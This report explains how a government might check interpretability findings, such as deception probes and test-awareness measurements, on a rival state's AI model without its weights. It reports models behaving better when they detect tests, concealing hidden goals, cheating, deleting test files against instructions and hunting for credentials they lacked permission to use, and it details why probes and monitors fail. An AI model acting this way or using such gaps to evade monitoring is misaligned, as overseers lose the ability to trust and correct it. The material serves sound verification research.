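# Reproducing interpretability findings on a rival state's AI model without access to its weights

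## What would be checked, and why are the weights withheld?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it runs, while most testing examines only the model's outputs. Its findings are measurements, such as a particular pattern of numbers that appears inside a model when it outputs a false statement or classifies a task as a test. AI companies make such measurements on their own models and publish some of them. These findings are hard to use between rival governments, because a government cannot repeat a measurement on its rival's model without some access to the model's internals, and the rival will not hand the model over.

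In this report, the host is the government of the country where the model is kept, together with the developer that holds it. The inspector is the government that wants to check a finding about the model, or a body acting for that government.

The United States and China are the obvious pair. In September 2026 they agreed to begin talks on the most advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither the testing talks nor the channel amounts to an inspection or a joint halt in training. But the channel might carry a warning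 that one side's model deceives its own developers, and the side that receives the warning will want to know whether it is true.

### Weights, activations and probes

A language model processes text through a long series of arithmetic operations. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A stack of layers then repeatedly updates each list, mixing in information from the surrounding text, until the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the lists. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and prompt. The activations are the lists that the layers produce for a particular input. They change with each new input and are lost when the computation ends unless someone records them.

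A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from some point in the model and returns a score. In its most common form, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, use as their baseline, the calculation is one line:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that sets how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. Both w and b belong to the probe and are separate from the model's weights. To find them, researchers run the model on answers they have labelled truthful or deceptive, record h for each, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activations over the deceptive answers minus the average over the truthful ones.

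Suppose a toy model has only three activations per token, and the probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. One answer produces h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.8), which scores 3 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2. Another produces h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), which scores 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.1. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the first answer as deceptive and passes the second. If the threshold were raised to 2.5, the probe would pass both answers, even with the same model.

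With real probes, the choice of threshold matters just as much. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports that read one layer of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. To check a claim that a probe detects deception, an inspector therefore needs the layer, the threshold and the test data.

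*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on small open models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion weights, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason step by step. The paper also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model, so there may be no single "deception direction" for two governments to agree on.

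Probes also generalize poorly from one kind of lie to another. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained scored 0.84 on lies a model told about itself under instruction, such as claiming to be human. It scored 0.13 on lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge, which means it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A new probe, trained on examples of that second kind of lie and reading the activations at a follow-up question, scored 0.95. The activations very likely contained the information all along, and the original probe was reading the wrong direction in them.

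### Features and steering

To train a probe, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and almost all the f's are zero on any given input. The dictionary is useful because a model uses the same numbers to represent many concepts, so a single activation usually has no clear meaning on its own. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers name a feature, for example "deception" or "being tested", by looking at the passages where it is strongly active. The name is their interpretation, and two teams could agree on every number and still disagree about the name. Features are not necessarily stronger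 evidence than a plain probe. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes built on features did about as well as probes built on the raw activations.

A high score from a probe or a feature is a correlation, possibly with the wrong thing. Moustafa and colleagues describe earlier work in which probes failed to distinguish lying from negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activity. Researchers usually test for cause by steering. They pick a direction v and, partway through the computation, replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the direction. The model then continues from the altered activations.

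In the toy example, subtracting 1.2 from the first activation of the flagged answer lowers its probe score from 2.2 to −0.2. That drop is just arithmetic on the probe, so the test is whether the model now answers differently. A careful experiment also makes changes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough change will disturb a model. A related method, concept erasure, deletes the information about one concept from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists concept erasure among the tools an outside evaluator could use.

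### Kinds of access

How much of this an inspector can do depends on the access the host allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard terms for AI, which come from software testing. With black-box access, the inspector sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a paying customer does. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, which may include activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access gives the inspector the model's weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change somewhere in the model would alter the output) and lets the inspector train the model further.

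Casper and colleagues add a variant called de facto white-box access, in which the inspector may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. This variant is the relevant one for rival states, because checking a probe requires at least recorded activations, and steering also requires a way to modify them, but neither strictly requires the inspector to take a copy of the weights.

### Why output tests may not settle a claim of deception

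Staying with black-box access would be much simpler, and there is a respectable case for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for any audit, partly on the ground that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds as long as the model behaves the same way in testing as it does in ordinary use.

Current models do not always do so. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and often also for the change in behaviour that may follow. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one of the more direct experiments. Apollo's business is testing frontier models and it is arguing for more access to them, so its conclusions call for some caution. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. The model's rate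 of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when remarks about being in a test were removed, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when such remarks were inserted.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a rougher experiment that points the same way. When a line at the top of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recognise tests, so either government would face this problem when inspecting the other's models.

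Disguising tests better helps only up to a point. More capable models notice artificial settings more easily, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a deeper obstacle: many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to have given a model yet, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

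Reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is not enough either. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the institute's figures for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, but the rate at which the model raised the matter unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

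Evaluators with access to a model's internals can use steering to get round this. Anthropic suppressed an internal direction linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and saw a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, while random directions had a much smaller effect, according to a passage Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov's shortform*. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic found something similar in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot steer the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

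Some of the evidence is less alarming. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, raising its success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowering it if it was wrong. Other researchers, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, find that inserting or removing remarks about a test has at most a small effect on a model's answers. These findings offer an inspector limited reassurance, because a test that may err in either direction by an unknown amount is a poor basis for accusing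 or clearing another government.

Even if no model ever recognised a test, outputs alone could still fail to distinguish a true denial from a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that truthfully denied having a hidden goal with one that had the goal and lied about it. The transcripts had the same structure, so nothing in the outputs could separate them, but a probe on the activations could, with an AUROC of 0.995.

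Access to activations does not guarantee an answer, though. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its replies with a symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning, and then tried to predict the symbol from the activations. None of the ten probes or two other families of methods they used worked reliably.

### Why the host keeps the weights

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, but running the finished model takes far less computing power. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can use the model without repeating the training, train it further or remove its refusals. The host cannot recall a copy or find out how many more exist. An inspector who loads the weights onto its own machines therefore has the model itself, unlike a missile inspector, who only counts the weapons.

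A stolen copy would also make the host's own systems easier to attack. Casper and colleagues point out that white-box methods are more efficient than black-box ones at finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. An input that works on the copy would probably work on the original.

Keeping the weights on its own premises does not end the host's fear of theft. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives the general rule that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Tlaie and Farrell list theft and manipulation among the dangers of remote evaluation, and include states among the attackers to plan for. The host's fear therefore extends to every activation and gradient that leaves the building.

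The inspector fears being deceived. A host could present a milder model than the one it uses, tamper with the software that reports the activations, or prepare the model for a test it knows is coming. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires a scheme to protect models, data and code from theft, and to work even against a state determined to hide a violation. It also distinguishes declared from undeclared activity, because an inspector could check a declared model flawlessly and learn nothing about another that the host never mentioned.

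These fears pull against each other, since more access for the inspector usually means more exposure for the host.

### A host that announces and a host that denies

The fears differ depending on who made the claim. If the host announces that it has found deception in its own model, it wants the inspector to believe it, so it has reason to cooperate, and the inspector has an original probe to examine. But the host also chose that probe, the threshold and the test data, so the inspector has to consider that the host may have staged the alarm, or at least exaggerated it, to make a rival slow down.

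If the host denies everything and the inspector's suspicion comes from output tests, a whistleblower or its intelligence services, there may be no probe to re-run. The inspector must then bring its own, and the host would like it to find nothing. A clean result is weak evidence, because a probe that works on one kind of lie can miss another completely. A denying host also gains from a high detection threshold, whereas a host announcing a finding gains from a low one. In the *AgentDecept* experiment, halving the permitted false alarms eliminated two thirds of the detections. The parties would have to agree on the threshold before anyone runs the test.

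An error in checking a finding would do the most harm if the two states had agreed that a confirmed finding stops training on both sides. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that holds back alone can end up at a strategic disadvantage, and that rivals may cooperate only if each can verify what the other does. Under such an agreement, the inspector would halt its own programme needlessly if it confirmed a faked finding. If it rejected a real one, both sides would carry on training, even though one of them already had good reason to think it should stop.

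## What counts as reproducing a probe or feature finding?

The two governments have to agree on what "reproduced" means before anyone runs a test, because the same finding can pass a weak check and fail a stricter one. It helps to distinguish three grades of reproduction. In a re-run, the inspector repeats the original test on the same model, with the same probe and data. In a replication, the inspector tests the same claim on the same model with fresh data or a newly trained probe. In an independent rediscovery, the inspector reaches the finding with its own method and never uses the original probe or feature.

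All three grades check the measurement, but they don't show whether the host supplied the right model or trained it to score well on a known probe.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

In its case for deeper access, Apollo Research cites a finding that would suit such a check. Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising a test without mentioning it 6.5% of the time, but openly mentioned one only 0.8% of the time.

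The measurement comes from the model's system card, the technical report in which Anthropic describes its tests. The percentages are shares of turns, or single replies by the model, in audits where an AI investigator plays the user and sets up risky or tempting situations. Anthropic used a language model to remove transcripts whose scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. From the rest, it took the activations at the punctuation mark just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write. A second model, called an activation verbalizer, turned those activations into short English descriptions, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Anthropic graded the descriptions and found no sign of awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken.

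The 6.5% does not come from a linear probe (w·h + b). Anthropic did build one from prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that did not, but calls it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

The rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic also counted conversation branches (each conversation as the model sees it) and found unspoken awareness in 28.7% of them. Most of the complete investigations contained some, perhaps because a few end with a "debrief" that discusses evaluation openly. An inspector who counted branches instead of turns would get a rate more than four times as high from the same data, and might accuse the host of hiding the problem.

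Apollo Research also reports a later Anthropic result from natural language autoencoders, another method that describes activations in words. Those descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. Apollo Research doesn't say what the 16% is a percentage of or which test set was used, so it may be a higher estimate of the same thing or a measurement of something else.

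### What a re-run needs, and what it misses

The materials depend on the grade. For the Mythos Preview finding they would be these:

| Material | In the Mythos Preview finding | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version of the model that Anthropic measured | All three grades |
| Layer and token position | The layer the verbalizer reads; the mark before each reply | Re-run; replication |
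| Probe weights | The verbalizer | Re-run; replication on fresh data |
| Probe training data | The data that trained the verbalizer | Replication with a newly trained probe |
| Threshold | The grading rules, including what counts as "ambiguous" | Re-run; replication |
| Prompts and transcripts | The filtered audit transcripts | Re-run |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model and the verbalizer choose their words | Replication on fresh conversations; the verbalizer's part of a re-run |

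An ordinary linear probe is a few thousand numbers, and a host could publish it without much worry. But Anthropic made the verbalizer by training an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so sharing it would mean sharing a frontier model. Even the weakest grade of check would therefore have to run on the host's side.

The checkpoint matters because a feature can change role during training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted over the later stages of training. It ran its analyses of Mythos Preview's internals on various early versions, so an inspector who tested only the released model could get a different result even if everyone was honest.

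For a re-run, the inspector can feed the saved transcripts back through the model and record the activations, so the model does not have to write the same replies again. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did this with lies from four open models.

If the numbers match, the host did not invent or miscopy them. But a re-run also repeats any mistake in the original code. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe trained on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe from its description and could not match that figure until they copied an apparent discrepancy in the released code.

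The method as described averages the probe's scores over each answer, then sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues followed the description, detection on a role-play test set fell from 96% to 73.2%, but an inspector who re-ran the original code would have confirmed the 96%.

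### How many cases a replication takes

Fresh data protects the inspector against a lucky sample, and against a test set that the host chose because it gave the desired answer. The amount of data depends on how precise the result has to be. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.065 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 0.015, so the inspector would report 6.5% plus or minus 1.5 points. Reducing the margin to half a point would require about 9,300 cases.

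The parties can use the same arithmetic to judge whether two results really disagree. Suppose the host measures 6.5% on 1,000 cases and the inspector gets 5.0% on another 1,000. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so a gap of 1.5 points is not evidence of cheating. The parties should agree in advance how large a gap counts as a failure, because otherwise each will choose the threshold that suits it.

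Turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, though, so they are not independent cases. If each conversation has m turns and the correlation between them is r, then n turns carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. In Anthropic's study, a comparison set of ordinary coding sessions averaged about six turns per session. With m = 6 and an assumed r of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so 1,000 turns count as 500. The margin then widens to 2.2 points, and a half-point margin requires nearly 19,000 turns.

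A larger sample does nothing about the detector's own errors. Some flagged turns will be false alarms, and the detector will miss some real cases:

flagged rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Rearranged, this gives

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the detector catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 6.5% of turns, the actual prevalence would be (0.065 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or about 5.9%. In 1,000 turns, the model would have recognised the test in about 59. The detector would flag 56 of those and 9 of the other 941, so about one flag in seven would be false.

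If the false-positive rate were 5%, the same 6.5% of turns flagged would imply a prevalence of 1.7%. If the false-positive rate were 6.5%, it would imply no awareness. Two governments that assumed different false-positive rates could therefore agree on every flagged turn and still disagree about whether the model ever recognised a test.

### Probes on lies they were not trained on

An inspector can also replicate a finding by training a new probe, which takes little data or access in familiar settings. Goyal and colleagues trained small probes to detect lies that a model told under instruction, repeating each setting 64 times with different random choices. Using activations from only the layer nearest the output, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a host could support a decent replication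 of this kind by exposing a single layer.

The same probes did much worse on other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 on new kinds. The probes did worst on a test in which a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.49 on that test, no better than guessing. More training data usually lowered scores on new kinds of lies slightly, plausibly because the probe fitted the original kind more closely. Moustafa and colleagues' probe failed similarly when they moved it from one kind of lie to another.

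Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested a harder kind of transfer. They first measured detectors on prompted lies in 31 open models. All the detectors did better on more capable models, which is encouraging for inspecting frontier systems. They then trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. One group, for example, assumed the user was a woman and tailored its answers to that, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

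They trained the detectors from scratch for each of these models. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. The score of a probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

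The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary harmless answers was in the wrong place. The parties could agree on a threshold in good faith and find it useless on the data that matters. They would do better to agree on a procedure for setting the threshold, using data that includes answers of the kind under dispute.

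Both studies tested transfer on open models much smaller than today's frontier systems, and researchers had deliberately induced most of the lies. Lies that arise unplanned in a frontier model's training could be easier or harder to detect. For now, a host's success on prompted lies is little evidence of how well its probe would detect the hidden objectives that a rival government would worry about.

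### Why two feature dictionaries disagree

An inspector who trains its own sparse autoencoder to reproduce a feature finding may not find the feature. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and the result depends heavily on them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the small open model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35%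 of the features in any one of them appeared in no other.

Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no similar feature. The instability also depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type gave more consistent results, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries found over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

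Agreement can also be misleading. An earlier study had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection it used had started from the same seed, so the shared starting point probably contributed to the match. An inspector who wants an independent result should choose their own seed and keep it secret from the host.

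Later work suggests the disagreement is less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Yet groups of unstable features often spanned the same space in different autoencoders.

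For example, suppose one dictionary contains three perpendicular directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the other contains (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/√3. That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it has no match under the 0.7 rule, even though it lies entirely within the space they span. An inspector should therefore compare the spaces that the directions span, or the effects of steering, before telling the host that its feature does not exist.

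Two of Anthropic's own methods disagreed in this way. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. It may well be right, but it also warns that verbalizers can invent details. A rival government would not have to accept the host's view of which method had failed.

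### Positive and negative controls

Controls are cases whose answer the parties already know. The detector should report the property in positive controls, where it is present, and not in negative controls, where it is absent. Controls are the only practical way for an inspector to estimate the two error rates in the prevalence formula.

As a negative control, Anthropic used 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested test awareness in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. If the turns were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.1% to 0.5%, well below 6.5%. But routine coding is very different from an audit about nuclear smuggling or blackmail, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes use. Tense conversations that nobody staged would be a better control, but they are hard to find.

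Anthropic removed transcripts in which the scenario mentions evaluation or monitoring, but some of these are obvious positive controls. If the model has just read that it is being tested and the verbalizer's description doesn't mention this, the verbalizer is not much use.

Turns in which the model openly mentions a test provide another positive control. Anthropic's chart divides the 7.6% into turns where the model spoke of a test, turns where the verbalizer detected awareness, and turns where both happened. Two of these groups are 6.5% and 0.8%, which leaves about 0.3% for the third. Depending on whether "both" is the 0.3% or the 0.8%, the verbalizer caught roughly a quarter or three quarters of the turns in which the model spoke of a test. Either figure is well below the assumed true-positive rate of 95%. With a 1% false-positive rate, a true-positive rate of 73% would raise the estimated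 prevalence from 5.9% to 7.6%, and a rate of 27% would raise it to about 21%. The shortfall may have an innocent explanation, since the verbalizer reads a position before the reply begins and would miss a suspicion that arises halfway through. An inspector should still begin by asking the host how many turns fall in the "both" group.

Controls are more useful if the inspector mixes them into the test set without telling the host which ones they are. The inspector can also train a probe on shuffled labels. That probe should score about 0.5, and if it does better, some information about the answers has leaked into the test.

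### Does the score measure deception?

A probe can pass all of this and still measure something that only tends to accompany deception. In most training data, a lie differs from an honest answer in several ways. It may be a less likely continuation, follow a different system prompt, or break an instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what probes respond to, using tests that set truth against one of these other properties. In the simplest test, a model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer appears in square ones. A probe for truth should prefer the correct answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine versions of earlier probes tested scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they ranked the wrong answer in square brackets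 as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.96, but it ranked truth and falsehood the wrong way round in other tests.

They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes separated these false answers from the models' normal ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the false answers always came after a prompt describing the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Re-running the "did you lie?" probe on the original data would have reproduced its AUROC of 0.90, but the score fell to 0.33 when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same prompt.

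Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with examples that break these links, and it scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on each of the three tests that set truth against another property. They had designed its training data with those properties in mind, so the perfect scores are not very surprising. A result on Gemma 4 31B is more worrying, because the "did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly there but scored 0.171 on the character test. It was evidently responding to some other property that nobody had thought to test, and a control can rule out only the alternative explanation it was designed for.

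The parties may define lying differently, so they could disagree about whether the same transcript contains a lie. For von Klinski and colleagues, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it claims that the Earth is flat, because the claim contradicts what the model maintains as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite of what it says at that moment, and they allow that role-play may change the belief, in which case the claim would be sincere.

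Labels are another source of error. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the labels for the harmful-request test on which Llama's probe scored 0.49. Its labels differed for 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If the original label was wrong in every such case, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.77, so bad labels could explain part of the probe's failure but not all of it.

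Correct labels are hard to get because someone has to establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things, and found limited evidence that most of the models believed anything contrary to what they said. For their own 13 models, they kept only the lies in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that such a detector could find.

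Steering gives more direct evidence. Anthropic suppressed three directions in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, related to test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it suppressed directions derived from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with misuse. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This supports the claim that test awareness restrains the model's misbehavior, but provides little evidence that the model was hiding a tendency to deceive.

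Steering results can also be hard to interpret. In one case, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, and Anthropic adjusted a feature it had named "unsafe and risky code". Both weakening and strengthening the feature reduced the searching, in the first case because the model went about its task by ordinary means and in the second because it refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. Two inspectors who chose different strengths could therefore honestly report opposite effects from the same feature.

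Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other audit methods. The claim that one government sends to another should therefore report measurements an inspector can check: the share of transcripts flagged in a stated set, the error rates on agreed controls, and the change in behaviour at a stated steering strength. "The model is deceptive" is an interpretation of those results, which the two sides would have to debate separately.

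## How can the inspector know it is testing the right model?

All of these checks depend on the inspector measuring the model that the host actually uses. If the host substitutes another model, the inspector can run every check correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names this as one of the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models.

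A host that denies having a deceptive model could present a release from before the trait appeared. It could also present a smaller model from the same family, which may not be capable enough to deceive anyone. With more effort, the host could train a copy of the real model until the trait no longer shows. This copy would be the hardest to recognise because it would keep most of the original's knowledge and writing style. A host that announces a finding could instead train a model to show the trait, much as Cooney and colleagues trained their 13 models to conceal things.

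Substitution already happens in commerce, where resellers of access to well-known models can save money by serving cheaper ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a survey in which about 46% of the services tested failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be the far smaller GLM-4-9B. A government hiding a dangerous model would have a stronger motive than a reseller and far more resources.

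### Committing to the weights

The simplest safeguard is a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the host to one file without revealing its contents. The host runs the file of weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the string to the inspector. With the common standard SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long, even for a trillion weights. When the test begins, the computer that will run the model applies the same function to the file it has loaded, and the inspector checks whether the two strings match.

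Changing even one weight produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string, or to work back from the string to the weights. The string therefore reveals almost nothing about the weights, and a match shows that the file has not changed since the host committed to it.

A match does not show that the host uses the file for anything. The host could commit to a mild model, present the same model for inspection and run a different one throughout.

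The commitment also covers only what was hashed. A host could leave the weights unchanged but add a few lines of code that suppress a direction linked to deception while the model runs. The host should therefore also commit to the code that runs the model, any standing instructions, and any add-on weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest establishing a model's identity by showing that the evaluation uses the same code and weights as training or deployment.

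The host could also prepare a file specially for the inspection if it commits only after learning what the inspector suspects. Committing to each checkpoint as it is saved during training would make this harder, and would let the inspector ask for the exact checkpoint on which the host made a finding.

The host's computer could still report the right string while running another file, so the inspector needs a report from hardware it trusts. Attestation is meant to provide one.

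### Re-running records of real use

The inspector can use the host's records to check whether the committed file is the model actually in use. Each record would contain a prompt, the model's reply, the settings, and the random seed used to choose among possible words. The host commits to the whole log before the inspector picks records at random, so the host cannot alter just the ones that will be checked. A computer that both sides trust then runs the chosen records on the committed weights and checks whether the replies are consistent with them.

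On a computer with exact arithmetic, a model would always give the same reply to the same prompt unless randomness was added deliberately. Real computers round their intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. If a machine kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would leave 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 would give 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the machine is processing at that moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different replies.

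Comparing whole replies would therefore raise constant false alarms, because one different word early on changes everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues compare the reply token by token instead. The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's score for every possible token at each position. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to these scores and taking the highest total:

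chosen token = the one with the largest (score + T × noise)

T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the same noise, so the checker can work out which token the model should have chosen.

For example, suppose T is 1, the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model should write "no". A rounding difference of 0.001 would not change that. But a different model with scores of 3.0 and 0.5 would have totals of 3.1 and 1.3, so it would write "yes". The checker would then find "yes" in the record, even though its total should have been 0.2 below the total for "no". One such gap is weak evidence of a different model, but the gaps add up over hundreds of tokens.

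In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the model as claimed. The method could identify a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing some of the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A different model should be easier to spot than a compressed copy, though the main experiments did not test this.

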